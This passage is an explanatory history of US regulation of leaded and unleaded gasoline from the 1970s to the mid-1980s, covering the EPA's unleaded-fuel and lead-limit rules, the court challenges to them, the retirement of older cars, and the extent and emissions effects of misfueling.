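Other companies were less willing. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, told the same subcommittee a week before Cole that he had hoped to confine converters to California, where the 1975 limits would be strictest, but now also expected to fit them to about 15 percent of Ford's cars for the other 49 states. If California accounted for a tenth of Ford's sales, as it did for the industry, fewer than a quarter of all Ford cars would have had converters. Cole said that "perhaps all" of GM's cars would need or benefit from them.

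Curbside Classic, a website on car history, disputes the legend that Cole decided the matter for the whole industry, but it argues that GM's market share made it much easier to require a nationwide supply of unleaded gasoline. The law strengthens that argument, because it let the EPA regulate a fuel only to protect devices in general use or close to it. The converter clearly qualified once GM committed to it. If GM had preferred CVCC engines or thermal reactors, the oil companies would have had a much better case against the agency.

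### Why someone had to move first

The auto and oil industries each had reason to wait for the other. A car with a converter was a poor purchase if its owner could not find unleaded gasoline on a long trip, but gas stations had little reason to invest in unleaded pumps if few customers drove such cars.

Figures that Mobil submitted to the EPA show how weak the early incentive was for a filling station. As Wright reported in his opinion on the oil companies' lawsuit, an extra pump and the related equipment cost a retailer about $5,000 to $6,000. Mobil forecast the share of cars on the road that would need unleaded gasoline:

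| Year | Share of cars needing unleaded gasoline |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 1% |
| 1975 | 10% |
| 1976 | 24% |
| 1977 | 36% |
| 1978 | 48% |

If a station sold 200,000 gallons a year and its customers matched the forecast, it would have sold 20,000 gallons of unleaded fuel in 1975, and the equipment would have cost 25 to 30 cents for each of those gallons. The station would have recovered that cost over several years as the number of converter cars grew, but a nearby competitor could save money by waiting. Refiners also had to clean or replace contaminated tanks, pipes and trucks.

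The deadlock was only partial. Mobil told the EPA in August 1971 that eight major oil companies had introduced an unleaded grade, and that seven were extending their facilities so that larger stations could sell three grades. But only Amoco was delivering unleaded gasoline on a large scale when the EPA studied the market. Without a government requirement, oil companies would probably have supplied busy stations in large cities first. A carmaker selling nationwide also needed unleaded pumps in small towns and along highways before its first converter cars reached the road.

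Congress had foreseen this difficulty and allowed the EPA to regulate fuel to protect devices that were not yet in general use. The agency could therefore require unleaded gasoline before most of the cars with converters existed.

### The rule of January 10, 1973

The EPA gave advance notice of a rule on lead in January 1971, proposed one in February 1972 and held hearings in three cities. It then split the proposal, sending the health-based limits on lead back for further comment and issuing the final unleaded requirement on January 10, 1973. The requirement's main provisions took effect on July 1, 1974, in time for the first 1975-model cars.

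From that date, every station that had sold at least 200,000 gallons in any year since 1971 had to offer at least one unleaded grade. That grade needed a Research octane number of at least 91, the rating GM and Ford had designed their engines for. Stations above 2,000 feet could sell a slightly lower octane because engines are less likely to knock in thin air. The volume threshold, which Mobil had suggested, covered about 160,000 stations. These made up 45 percent of the total and sold two thirds of the gasoline. Most small retailers fell under the threshold and did not have to pay for a new pump.

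The rule originally also required anyone who owned or controlled six or more stations to offer unleaded fuel at 60 percent of them. In October 1973 the EPA proposed dropping this requirement. It had found that the requirement added 40,000 to 90,000 stations but did little to spread the supply geographically.

The limit on trace lead, 0.05 grams per gallon, was a compromise. Most carmakers had first asked for 0.03 grams or less, and oil companies wanted 0.07, which they thought they could meet with their pipes and trucks. The EPA set a maximum instead of just an average because one tankful of high-lead gasoline could poison a converter. It also limited phosphorus, another catalyst poison, to 0.005 grams per gallon, half the level it had first proposed.

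Some evidence suggested that the industry could comply. About 92 percent of Amoco's unleaded gasoline already met the ceiling, as did samples from 54 of 55 stations in the New York City area. But *A Method of Distributing Unleaded Gasoline* (1975) found the usual handling procedures inadequate, and the company concerned adopted new ones throughout its network after field tests.

The EPA used the size of the pump nozzle to keep leaded gasoline out of the new cars:

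| Part | Required diameter |
|---|---|
| Leaded nozzle, outside | at least 0.930 inch (23.6 mm) |
| Filler inlet of a converter car, inside | at most 0.910 inch (23.1 mm) |
| Unleaded nozzle, outside | at most 0.840 inch (21.3 mm) |

The nozzle on a leaded gasoline pump was too wide to enter the filler inlet of a car with a converter. If someone held it against the opening and tried to pour, the inlet had to trigger the nozzle's automatic shutoff. The narrower unleaded nozzle fitted both old and new cars, so owners of older cars could choose either fuel. Manufacturers also had to put "Unleaded Gasoline Only" labels on the dashboard and beside the filler until the EPA removed the requirement in 1996, when it banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles (Federal Register, 1996).

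A retailer who put leaded gasoline into a car labeled for unleaded fuel risked a penalty of $10,000 a day. If lead had contaminated the unleaded gasoline before it reached the car, the refiner whose brand the station displayed was also liable, even if the refiner had done nothing wrong. At an unbranded station, the distributor was liable instead of the refiner.

### The exhaust limits are delayed but the pump date stays

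Carmakers had asked the EPA for a one-year suspension of the 1975 exhaust limits, which the law allowed, but the agency had refused. On February 10, 1973, a month after the EPA issued the fuel rule, the D.C. Circuit told it to reconsider in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. On April 11 the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the suspension and set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones for California.

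The table compares the original limits with the interim ones and with those that finally applied in 1981, all in grams per mile.

| Limits | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for 1975 (nitrogen oxides for 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim, 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Model year 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

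Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require converters on every car sold there, about a tenth of the national total. He thought most models sold elsewhere could do without them. He wanted to give manufacturers experience with converters while avoiding the production failures that might follow if every company had to make them for every car in the first year.

At this point, the link between exhaust limits and the requirement to sell unleaded gasoline was at its weakest. If only California cars had converters, requiring the sale of unleaded gasoline in Maine or Florida was hard to justify. Ruckelshaus kept the requirement because California cars would travel to other states and because a significant number of cars sold in those states would also have converters. Testimony by Iacocca and Cole the following month supported the second reason, and GM's plans in particular went well beyond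 what the interim limits required.

Because the limits were lenient, some cars could meet them while treating only part of their exhaust. According to Curbside Classic, many of Ford's 1975 V8 models had a converter on the exhaust from only one of their two rows of cylinders, so half of the exhaust went untreated. These cars still needed unleaded gasoline, so they added as much to demand for it as converter-equipped cars that met a strict standard.

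### Amoco Oil v. EPA

Oil companies challenged the fuel rule in the D.C. Circuit, which decided *Amoco Oil v. EPA* on May 1, 1974, two months before stations had to start selling unleaded fuel. The largest companies objected only to their liability for contaminated gasoline. Smaller companies attacked the whole rule, including the duty to sell unleaded fuel.

The smaller companies argued that the law let the EPA control only fuels that damaged emission devices, as leaded gasoline did. Unleaded gasoline did not damage them, so the companies said the agency could not require anyone to sell it. Wright answered that the rule did control leaded gasoline, because large stations could sell it only if they also offered an unleaded grade. He also relied on the Senate's addition of the word "control" to the law. He reasoned that if the EPA could only ban leaded gasoline from converter cars, it could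 do nothing to encourage carmakers to install converters.

The companies pointed out that other emission systems existed and that some might run on leaded gasoline. Wright accepted this, but the law required a comparison only of devices in general use or close to it, and the companies had offered no evidence that another system would reach that stage by 1976. Ruckelshaus had concluded that American carmakers would depend on converters for another five years.

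Wright left room for rival technologies. If one that needed no converter approached general use, the EPA would have to compare it with the converter before continuing the rule. The converter's early lead therefore had a legal effect as well as a commercial one, because a better device could not count against the unleaded requirement until carmakers were ready to use it widely.

The companies also said that the EPA had not published specific findings to support each part of the rule. The court held that the law required findings on whether to regulate the fuel, but not on every detail of the regulation. Wright conceded that the agency's forecast of average lead content under the 0.05-gram ceiling was partly "an informed hunch or guess". Until the rule took effect, no one could know how close to the ceiling refiners would keep their gasoline. The court let the EPA decide how to weigh the risk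 of poisoned converters if the ceiling was too high against the risk of unnecessary cleaning costs if it was too low.

The central dispute was whether the EPA should wait for the market to determine how many stations sold unleaded gasoline. The companies wanted it to wait, since the number of converter cars was still uncertain. Wright agreed that demand would eventually lead enough stations to sell unleaded, but saw no good reason to expect this during 1975 and 1976. If drivers could not find the fuel, new car sales might collapse and the introduction of converters would stall. He wrote that with so much at stake, the EPA did not have to take that risk.

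This reasoning is persuasive about the risk, but it is less certain how many stations would have sold unleaded gasoline voluntarily. Several large companies had begun selling it by 1971 and did not contest the duty to do so. The companies that did contest it were those least able to pay for a second supply. Independent sellers also feared that major refiners would keep scarce unleaded gasoline for their own stations. The EPA had promised to consider further measures if that happened, and the court found that promise adequate.

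The oil companies won only on liability, where the court ruled that a refiner or distributor could not be held responsible for contamination if it was not at fault. A distributor could avoid liability by proving that its own staff had not caused the contamination. A refiner also had to show that reasonable supervision of its contractors would not have prevented it. The court upheld the rest of the rule, including the duty to sell unleaded fuel and the trace-lead ceiling. Wright also ruled that the EPA did not need to prepare a separate environmental impact statement, because the Clean Air Act already required it to consider environmental effects and hear public comment.

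### Later delays

Congress and the EPA kept delaying the full exhaust limits after unleaded gasoline went on sale. In June 1974, soon after the oil embargo, Congress extended the interim limits to model year 1976 and allowed the EPA to postpone the full limits for another year. The agency did so in March 1975, amid concern that converters were turning sulfur in gasoline into sulfuric acid mist. In 1977 Congress moved the original hydrocarbon limit to model year 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981.

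Congress gave up its original limit for nitrogen oxides. The standard instead fell in steps, from 3.1 grams per mile to 2 and then to 1 in 1981, according to a chart by Johnson. Large filling stations had been selling unleaded gasoline for five years by the time carmakers had to meet the hydrocarbon limit that Congress had first set for 1975.

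## How new cars shrank the leaded market, and how misfueling slowed the change

In July 1975, a year after large filling stations had to start selling unleaded gasoline, more than 90 million of the 95 million cars on American roads predated the 1975 model year. Legal demand for leaded gasoline could fall only as owners scrapped these cars or drove them less. Some people also put leaded gasoline into cars built for unleaded, and this misfueling damaged converters and kept up the demand for lead.

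### How fast the old cars disappeared

If 8 percent of the remaining pre-1975 cars leave the road each year, the share left after t years is 0.92 to the power of t. That leaves 66 percent after five years, half after a little over eight years, and 43 percent after ten.

Gasoline sales also depend on how far each car travels, and owners tend to drive old cars less. If every surviving car covered 4 percent fewer miles each year, the total mileage of pre-1975 cars would fall to 29 percent of its original level after ten years. A limit on the lead in gasoline still works faster, because it affects every car that burns the fuel as soon as it takes effect.

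The EPA analysis *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) reproduced industry counts of the cars on the road each July. The table compares those counts with the 8 percent model. The 1985 figures in the last two columns are EPA projections.

| July | Pre-1975 cars, 8 percent model (millions) | Pre-1975 cars, counted (millions) | 1975 and later models, share of all cars |
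|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 5% |
| 1977 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 24% |
| 1979 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 42% |
| 1981 | 54.9 | 46.4 | 56% |
| 1983 | 46.5 | 35.9 | 67% |
| 1985 | 39.3 | 25.0 | 78% |

After ten years, only about 28 percent of the old cars remained, compared with 43 percent in the model. The model's figure is too high because it uses a constant rate of loss. Few cars reach the scrapyard in their early years. Of the 1975 models on the road in July 1976, about three quarters were still in use seven years later. But a fifth of all ten-year-old cars went out of use between July 1976 and July 1977. Since no new cars joined the pre-1975 group, its average age kept rising, and its annual losses grew from about 8 percent in the first year to 13 percent in 1979–80.

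Losses then settled at around 12 percent a year because owners were keeping old cars longer. By 1982–83, only an eighth of ten-year-old cars went out of use within a year. New car sales had also slumped. About 10.4 million 1979 models were on the road in July 1980, compared with only 7.4 million 1982 models in July 1983.

The change was also slower than the oil industry had expected. Mobil had forecast that 48 percent of cars would need unleaded gasoline in 1978. In July of that year, cars from the 1975 model year onward made up only 34 percent of the total, and some of those had no converter.

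### Why unleaded sales lagged behind the new cars

By 1985, about 78 percent of cars were 1975 or later models, but the EPA expected unleaded to make up only about 60 percent of gasoline sales that year. Using the trend in monthly Department of Energy figures, Schwartz and colleagues projected that unleaded's share of sales would be 67.5 percent in 1988. Their separate model of the vehicle fleet predicted essentially the same share.

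Misfueling accounted for almost half of the gap in 1985. If every driver had used the right fuel, unleaded would have had 68 percent of the market. Trucks probably explain much of the rest, because many could still legally use leaded gasoline. In the EPA's fleet model, vehicles legally using leaded gasoline accounted for 19 percent of car mileage in 1985 but 44 percent of the mileage of trucks weighing 6,000 to 10,000 pounds. Heavier gasoline trucks and farm machinery also used leaded fuel.

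The next table shows what the EPA expected if it left its 1982 limit on lead unchanged.

| Year | Unleaded share of gasoline | Unleaded share without misfueling | Misfuelers' share of leaded gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 60% | 68% | 20% |
| 1988 | 68% | 78% | 31% |
| 1992 | 75% | 86% | 45% |

Legal demand for leaded gasoline was shrinking as old vehicles wore out, but misfueling was growing as converter cars became more numerous and older. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that without new rules, leaded gasoline would never fall below about 20 percent of the market. When the EPA set the 1982 limit, it had expected total lead use to decline steadily, but use in 1983 was higher than it had projected, mainly because of misfueling.

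### A price gap that refining costs did not explain

In the mid-1980s, drivers paid on average about 7 cents more for a gallon of unleaded regular than for leaded regular. A refinery model used by the EPA estimated that unleaded cost less than 2 cents more to make. Other prices supported this estimate. Refiners trading the two grades among themselves priced unleaded 2 to 2.5 cents higher, and the wholesale gap on the Gulf Coast was about 3 cents at the end of 1983. Both grades traveled through the same pipelines, terminals and tank trucks, so distribution did not account for the remaining 4 or 5 cents.

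Schwartz and colleagues considered two explanations. Filling stations may have used leaded regular as a "fighting grade", advertised at a low price to attract customers, including those who would buy something else. Or they may have charged a higher markup on unleaded because its buyers were less sensitive to price. Buyers of leaded may have had lower incomes and searched harder for a cheap station.

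The EPA did not know which explanation was correct, and the answer mattered for policy. If leaded regular was the fighting grade, raising its production cost might lead stations to promote unleaded instead, and unleaded could become the cheaper fuel at the pump. If stations were exploiting differences between customers, raising that cost would narrow the price gap but might not reverse it.

The price gap had widened as converter cars spread. *Phasing Lead Out of Gasoline, a Case Study*, a slide presentation, lists average American prices that differ by about 2 cents a gallon in 1976, 4 cents in 1977–79 and 8 cents in 1982–85. It gives no source for the prices, but the 8-cent difference is close to the EPA's figure of 7 cents.

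When leaded gasoline was 7 cents a gallon cheaper, a driver who bought 800 gallons a year saved $56 by misfueling. Repairs offset part of that saving, because lead and its scavengers foul spark plugs and corrode exhaust systems. The EPA estimated that cutting the lead in leaded gasoline from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon would save about $17 in maintenance for every 10,000 miles. But drivers saw the pump price at every fill, and they could easily blame bad luck when a muffler rusted early. They also didn't have to pay to replace the damaged converter, since the car ran without it.

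Some drivers used leaded gasoline for its higher octane as well as its lower price. Leaded regular averaged about 89 octane and unleaded regular about 87, so a car that knocked on unleaded might not knock on leaded. For its cost calculations, the EPA assumed that half of misfuelers cared only about price and half also wanted the higher octane. Motorists interviewed for *Vehicle misfueling in California* mentioned price and performance, including engine knock, and some said they could not find unleaded gasoline.

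### How drivers got past the narrow filler inlet

The narrow filler inlet on cars with converters was easy to get around. Owners removed or damaged the metal restrictor inside the inlet, poured gasoline through a funnel, or found a leaded pump with a nozzle small enough to fit. In California, most misfueling involved an altered restrictor or filler neck. Once altered, the car could physically take leaded gasoline at every later fill.

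Stations occasionally sold mislabeled or contaminated gasoline, but this caused less than 1 percent of misfueling. A station could face a federal penalty if an attendant deliberately put leaded gasoline into a car labeled for unleaded. Federal law did not punish private owners who did the same thing, although many states had their own laws.

Self-service removed the attendant, who had the strongest legal reason to refuse to put leaded gasoline in a car that required unleaded. *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979* (1980) found that almost all misfueling took place at self-service pumps. The survey took place during a gasoline shortage, when some drivers might have bought whatever they could get, but about three quarters of the misfueled vehicles apparently ran on leaded gasoline routinely.

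### How common misfueling was

The California survey put the rate of misfueling in 1979 at 1.6 percent, and *Vehicle misfueling in California* put it at about 2 percent. The EPA's national surveys found 13.5 percent in 1982 and 15.5 percent in 1983. The methods help explain the difference. The 2 percent figure came from watching people refuel, so it measured how often they used leaded gasoline, whereas the EPA inspected vehicles. An observer at the pump would usually miss a driver who misfueled one time in five, but an inspector might still find an altered inlet.

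The EPA's figures were probably too low. Owners could refuse an inspection, and misfuelers had the most reason to do so. In 1982, refusal rates reached 44 percent in some areas without regular emissions tests. Families' purchase records also suggested that misfueling was more common than the inspections indicated, although many people did it only occasionally. *Patterns of vehicle misfueling in 1981 and 1982* used gasoline diaries kept by 5,000 families across the country and found that misfueling was widespread and varied by region and vehicle age.

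Schwartz and colleagues thought misfueling was increasing, but the evidence is less clear. The rise from 13.5 to 15.5 percent covers a single year, and a later EPA survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities found a rate of 14 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985). Together, the surveys suggest a steady rate of about one vehicle in seven.

The EPA had a better reason to expect misfueling to increase, which was that older cars were misfueled more often. In the 1983 survey, inspectors found misfueling in 5 percent of 1983 models, 10 percent of 1981 models and 26 percent of 1975 models. Schwartz and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data, with a rate of about 3 percent for a new car and a rise of 2.3 percentage points with each year of age. They assumed no further rise after ten years. If that pattern held, the national rate would climb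 as the average converter car got older.

The data did not follow the line closely. The rate jumped from 9 percent for 1980 models to almost 20 percent for 1979 models, a bigger difference than a gradual effect of age would produce. Some of the pattern may therefore have come from differences between model years or from chance in a limited sample. Newer cars might not have been misfueled as often as older ones had been at the same age, in which case the EPA's projections for the 1990s were too high.

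### What a tank of leaded gasoline did to exhaust

In *Casual misfueling of catalyst equipped vehicles*, the EPA tested how much damage occasional misfueling caused. Engineers measured emissions from five cars, ran each car on one tank of leaded gasoline and then three tanks of unleaded to let the catalyst recover, and repeated the sequence. Average hydrocarbon emissions first rose to 344 percent of their original level, and carbon monoxide to 204 percent. After the second recovery, hydrocarbons were still at 214 percent and carbon monoxide at 125 percent.

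The sample was only five cars, but an EPA overview of several test programs reported similar averages. One tank of leaded gasoline tripled hydrocarbon emissions and doubled carbon monoxide. Slightly poisoned catalysts recovered some of their activity on unleaded gasoline, but continued use of leaded gasoline caused permanent losses. Cars designed for the stricter 1980 limits then emitted more hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1975 limits allowed.

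*Misfueling emissions of three-way catalyst vehicles* reports later tests in which 29 cars with three-way converters ran on four to twelve tanks of gasoline averaging 1 gram of lead per gallon. The total amount of lead that had passed through the engine affected emissions most, and the rate of misfueling mattered less. A driver who used leaded gasoline only occasionally could therefore do much of the same damage, but over a longer period.

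The EPA used the following estimates of the extra pollution from a misfueled car, in grams per mile. The last row gives the 1981 model year exhaust limits for comparison.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra emissions, 1975–80 models | 2.67 | 17.85 | 0 |
| Extra emissions, 1981 and later models | 1.57 | 11.07 | 0.71 |
| Limit for 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

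Most early converter cars had oxidation catalysts, which did not remove nitrogen oxides, so misfueling did not raise their emissions of that pollutant. But misfueling a 1981 car added hydrocarbon emissions equal to almost four times the legal limit. The 1983 survey found misfueling in 10 percent of 1981 models, which would have raised average hydrocarbon emissions for that model year by about 0.16 grams per mile, more than a third of the limit.

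Schwartz and colleagues also estimated that cars first misfueled in 1986 would emit an extra 305,000 metric tons of hydrocarbons, 94,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 2.1 million tons of carbon monoxide over the rest of their lives. These totals discount later emissions by 10 percent a year, so the physical amounts would have been larger.

### Cars that had been driven abroad

Some American owners poisoned their converters with leaded gasoline because they were driving in countries where they could not buy unleaded. In 1975 the EPA considered unleaded gasoline generally available only in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A car with a converter that was driven anywhere else had probably used leaded gasoline, but it still carried a label certifying that it met American exhaust limits. The agency estimated that 35,000 to 40,000 such cars would enter the country each year with ruined converters.

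New regulations required these imported cars to have a new converter before final admission to the country (EPA, *Working Catalysts Required on Imported Cars*, 1975). The importer had to post a bond equal to the value of the car plus duty, and customs kept it until the EPA approved the work.

Owners could avoid the bond if the manufacturer or a government agency ran an approved replacement program. A manufacturer might take a deposit from an American who bought a car for delivery overseas and refund it once the owner had replaced the converter. Carmakers also had to put a label on the driver's doorpost stating whether the car had a converter and whether a program covered it. Customs officers could then see immediately which cars needed a bond. New cars that foreign manufacturers shipped to the United States for sale were exempt.

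Under the regulations, the EPA presumed that a car run continuously on leaded gasoline no longer met the emissions limits, so no one had to test individual cars or prove that their converters had failed. The presumption was reasonable, given the damage a single tank could do.

### Why the EPA turned back to leaded gasoline

The government had no checkpoint for misfueling at home comparable to the border, where customs officers could stop a returning car. By the mid-1980s, almost 100 million vehicles required unleaded gasoline, and they could refuel at more than 100,000 filling stations or from private tanks. In its 1979 report *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs*, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had already concluded that actively policing tampering would take a large staff and was probably impractical for the federal government.

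Regular emissions tests discouraged some misfueling. In 1982 the misfueling rate was 6.2 percent in areas that required tests and 15.1 percent elsewhere, but the gap narrowed the following year. Fewer than a fifth of vehicles were in areas with a testing program. At about $6.50 per inspection, extending annual tests to another 100 million vehicles would have cost $650 million a year. That was more than the EPA expected refiners to spend on cutting the lead in leaded gasoline to 0.10 grams per gallon. Even perfect enforcement would have reduced lead emissions by no more than 30 percent between 1986 and 1990, because most leaded gasoline went to vehicles that could legally use it.

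Misfueling also weakened an argument against further limits on lead. According to Newell and Rogers, manufacturers of lead additives told the government in the early 1980s that regulation was unnecessary because lead was already disappearing from gasoline. That would have been a reasonable forecast if only older vehicles had used leaded gasoline, but owners of cars with converters were also buying it. The EPA expected them to account for almost half of leaded sales by 1992.

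When the EPA cut the lead in leaded gasoline in 1985, it cited both the danger to health and its power to protect emission control devices. It had used the same power in 1973 to require the sale of an unleaded grade. By 1985, controlling exhaust emissions also depended on making leaded gasoline less attractive to drivers of cars with converters, or less harmful to the converters already on the road.

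The EPA expected a limit of 0.10 grams per gallon to do both. That little lead adds only about one octane point, so refiners would have to process the gasoline to more than 88 octane before adding lead to reach 89. That would cost more than making ordinary 87-octane unleaded. The gap between leaded and unleaded prices at the pump would then shrink or reverse, although drivers who wanted the extra octane might still choose leaded.

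Drivers who kept misfueling would also poison their converters more slowly. If total lead matters most, as the tests on 29 cars showed, a driver would need eleven tanks at 0.10 grams per gallon to do roughly as much damage as one tank at 1.10 grams. The 0.10-gram fuel would still contain twice the maximum lead allowed in unleaded gasoline, so regular misfueling could eventually disable a converter.

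No one had tested how drivers would respond. In their main projection, Schwartz and colleagues assumed that a limit of 0.10 grams would eliminate 80 percent of misfueling and that the interim limit of 0.50 grams would have no effect. They also calculated the results if misfueling stopped completely or continued unchanged. The EPA had been more confident that misfueling would disappear when it proposed the lower limit in August 1984. After seeing its 1983 survey results, the agency doubted that it could eliminate misfueling while any leaded gasoline remained on sale, and it began to consider a complete ban that could take effect as early as 1988.

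## Health evidence and the limits on lead in each gallon

When the EPA began to consider a ban, it had been trying to reduce the lead in gasoline on health grounds for more than a decade. Its administrator, Russell Train, announced the first limits on November 28, 1973. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the court had ordered the EPA a month earlier to decide within 30 days whether to regulate lead for health reasons. The order came in a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

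The EPA based the new limits on clause (A) of the fuel law, the health clause. Its January 1973 rule on unleaded fuel had relied on clause (B), which protected emission control devices.

### Two versions of the 1973 limits

The limits applied to each refinery's pooled average, which is the lead it used in a quarter divided by all the gallons of gasoline it made, leaded and unleaded together. The EPA's press release and the rule as printed in the Federal Register (1973), the government's daily record of new regulations, give different figures, in grams per gallon:

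| Year | Press release, by July 1 | Federal Register, from January 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1976 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1977 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1978 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1979 | none given | 0.5 |

Only the Federal Register text was binding. The difference seems to come from how the EPA calculated the limits. In January 1973 it had proposed limits for leaded gasoline alone, falling from 2 grams per gallon in 1975 to 1.25 in 1978. To convert these into averages across all gasoline, it multiplied each by the share of gasoline it expected to be leaded. For 1976, 1.7 grams times 69.8 percent came to 1.19. The press release lists this figure, rounded to 1.2, and the converted figures for 1977 and 1978. In the binding rule, the EPA eased the limits through 1978 to reduce the burden on refiners and added a final cut in 1979.

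The EPA expected lead use to fall 60 to 65 percent below its 1971 level. That depended on unleaded gasoline making up 49 percent of sales in 1978, a forecast that proved about as optimistic as Mobil's for converter cars. A refinery that sold less unleaded than expected would have had to put less lead in each leaded gallon to meet the limit.

Most refiners who commented preferred the pooled average. If the EPA had counted only leaded gasoline, a refinery's lead allowance would have depended only on its leaded gallons, and companies that made a lot of unleaded would have been at a disadvantage. The agency refused two other requests. Many refiners wanted to average over six months or a year, because winter gasoline needs less lead and they could have used the difference in summer. The EPA answered that people's exposure to lead in air and dust was highest in summer. Two refiners wanted to average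 across several refineries, but the agency feared that some regions would then get gasoline with more lead. It reversed that decision in 1982, when it let refineries trade lead allowances.

### The health case in 1973

The EPA originally proposed limits because it thought air with more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter endangered health. After reading the comments, it decided that nobody could establish a precise safe level. It argued instead that lead from exhaust added to an exposure that was already too high. It estimated that up to 25 percent of urban children were overexposed to lead. Food, water and old paint also contributed, but gasoline was a source the government could reduce quickly.

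The agency accepted that peeling paint was the main cause of lead poisoning severe enough to produce symptoms. Its case for regulating gasoline rested largely on dust. Lead particles from exhaust settle near roads, small children get the dust on their hands, and they swallow some of it. The evidence for this came in pieces:

- Dust outside city homes commonly contained 0.1 to 0.5 percent lead by weight. Federal rules already treated paint with more than 0.5 percent as a definite hazard to children.
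- House dust in Vermont contained more lead near busy roads than on side streets.
- Children in homes with high levels of lead in the dust had more lead on their hands.
- In Newark, New Jersey, lead poisoning and undue exposure were twice as common among children who lived close to major roads.
- In several studies, up to half of the overexposed children lived in homes without peeling lead paint.

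None of these findings was conclusive. For example, the Newark children may have lived in older buildings, with more old paint, than children farther from the roads. The EPA conceded that "not all links in the argument have been established beyond dispute".

Critics, most of them from industry, pointed to studies in which people who breathed more lead did not have more of it in their blood. In one survey of seven cities, New Yorkers had lower blood lead than Philadelphians although the air they breathed contained more lead. London taxi drivers who worked by day had about the same blood lead levels as those who worked at night. The EPA replied that such studies had not properly accounted for other sources of lead, such as food, or for differences in smoking. When it reanalyzed the seven-city data, it found that lead in the air had a significant effect on blood lead but was not the strongest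 influence. This modest result left open how much good a cut in gasoline lead would do.

### How much proof "will endanger" requires

Ethyl, DuPont and other makers of lead additives, along with a refiners' association, challenged the limits in the D.C. Circuit. On December 20, 1974, twelve days before the first limit would have taken effect, a panel set the rule aside, with one judge dissenting. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel said the EPA had to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the human body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

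The full court of nine judges vacated the panel's decision in March 1975 and heard the case again. In 1976 it upheld the limits by five votes to four. Wright, who had also written the opinion on the unleaded fuel rule, began with the ordinary meaning of the word "endanger". He reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town that comes through it unharmed, so a law that allows an agency to act against danger must allow it to act before harm occurs.

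Wright found support in another part of the Clean Air Act, section 108, which covers national air quality standards. Congress let the EPA list a pollutant under that section only if it "has an adverse effect" on health, which he took to mean actual harm. A stricter test made sense there because a listing forced every state to draw up a plan for controlling the pollutant. Since Congress used different words for fuel additives, Wright assumed it meant something different.

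Ethyl argued that even if the EPA did not have to prove harm, it had to show that harm was probable. Wright declined to set any fixed probability. He reasoned that danger depends on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity, so either a small risk of grave harm or a larger risk of lesser harm could justify regulation. In a recent case about mining waste in Lake Superior, another federal court had found a danger based on an unproven theory that swallowing the waste caused cancer. The EPA had gone further with lead by finding a "significant risk of harm", which Wright considered enough when the harm was widespread lead poisoning.

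The manufacturers also said that the agency had to show that gasoline lead was dangerous by itself. Wright answered that lead from every source adds to the same total in the body, so the effect of any one source can be understood only as part of that total.

Wright then considered how far the EPA could rely on judgment where facts were lacking. The House bill of 1970 would have required "specific findings" before the agency acted on health grounds. The final law dropped that requirement from clause (A) but kept a requirement for findings in clause (B). Wright inferred that Congress saw a difference between the two. Damage to a converter is a question of fact, but danger to health also involves a judgment about how much risk to accept. The court asked only whether the EPA's judgment about that risk had a rational basis in the evidence, and found that it did.

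The decision took away much of the advantage that clause (B) had offered in 1973, because the EPA could now limit lead on health evidence that it admitted was incomplete. A 2011 commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter criticized the reasoning, arguing that Wright went to great lengths to play down how unusual the EPA's risk assessment was so that he could fit it within the ordinary limits of judicial review. Four judges dissented, but the law later moved toward Wright's position, and by 1985 clause (A) covered air pollution that "may be reasonably anticipated to endanger" public health.

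### From the pooled average to the leaded gallon

The limits did not take effect as soon as the court approved them. Newell and Rogers report that the EPA postponed them through a series of adjustments until October 1979, almost five years after the original date. Large refiners then had to meet a pooled average of 0.8 grams per gallon for a year and 0.5 grams after that. Small refiners, who ran about 60 percent of refineries, had five limits depending on their size, the most lenient of which was 2.65 grams. Before October 1979, any fall in lead use must have come mostly from new cars that needed unleaded gasoline.

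A limit on the average lead content of all gasoline, leaded and unleaded, caps the total lead a refinery can use but not the amount in each leaded gallon. A refinery that makes 100 million gallons in a quarter under a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon can use 50 million grams of lead. If half of its gasoline is leaded, each leaded gallon can contain 1 gram. If the refinery then raises its unleaded output to 75 million gallons, it can put the same 50 million grams into the remaining 25 million gallons, or 2 grams in each, and still comply.

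Newell and Rogers say the EPA chose this method to encourage unleaded production. In 1973 the agency had claimed only that pooling was more neutral and would not discourage refiners from making unleaded. The method's drawback grew as old cars wore out and leaded sales shrank, because refiners could put more lead in each gallon of the leaded gasoline they still sold.

In October 1982, after a review in which the Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits, the EPA changed how it calculated them. From November, large refiners could use an average of 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon, and unleaded gallons no longer counted toward the average. The next table applies the old and new methods to the EPA's later projections of leaded gasoline's share of sales.

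| Year | Leaded share of sales | Lead allowed per leaded gallon, 0.5 g pooled limit | Lead allowed per 100 gallons of all gasoline, 0.5 g pooled limit | Lead allowed per 100 gallons of all gasoline, 1.1 g leaded-gallon limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 40% | 1.25 g | 50 g | 44 g |
| 1988 | 32% | 1.56 g | 50 g | 35 g |
| 1992 | 25% | 2.00 g | 50 g | 28 g |

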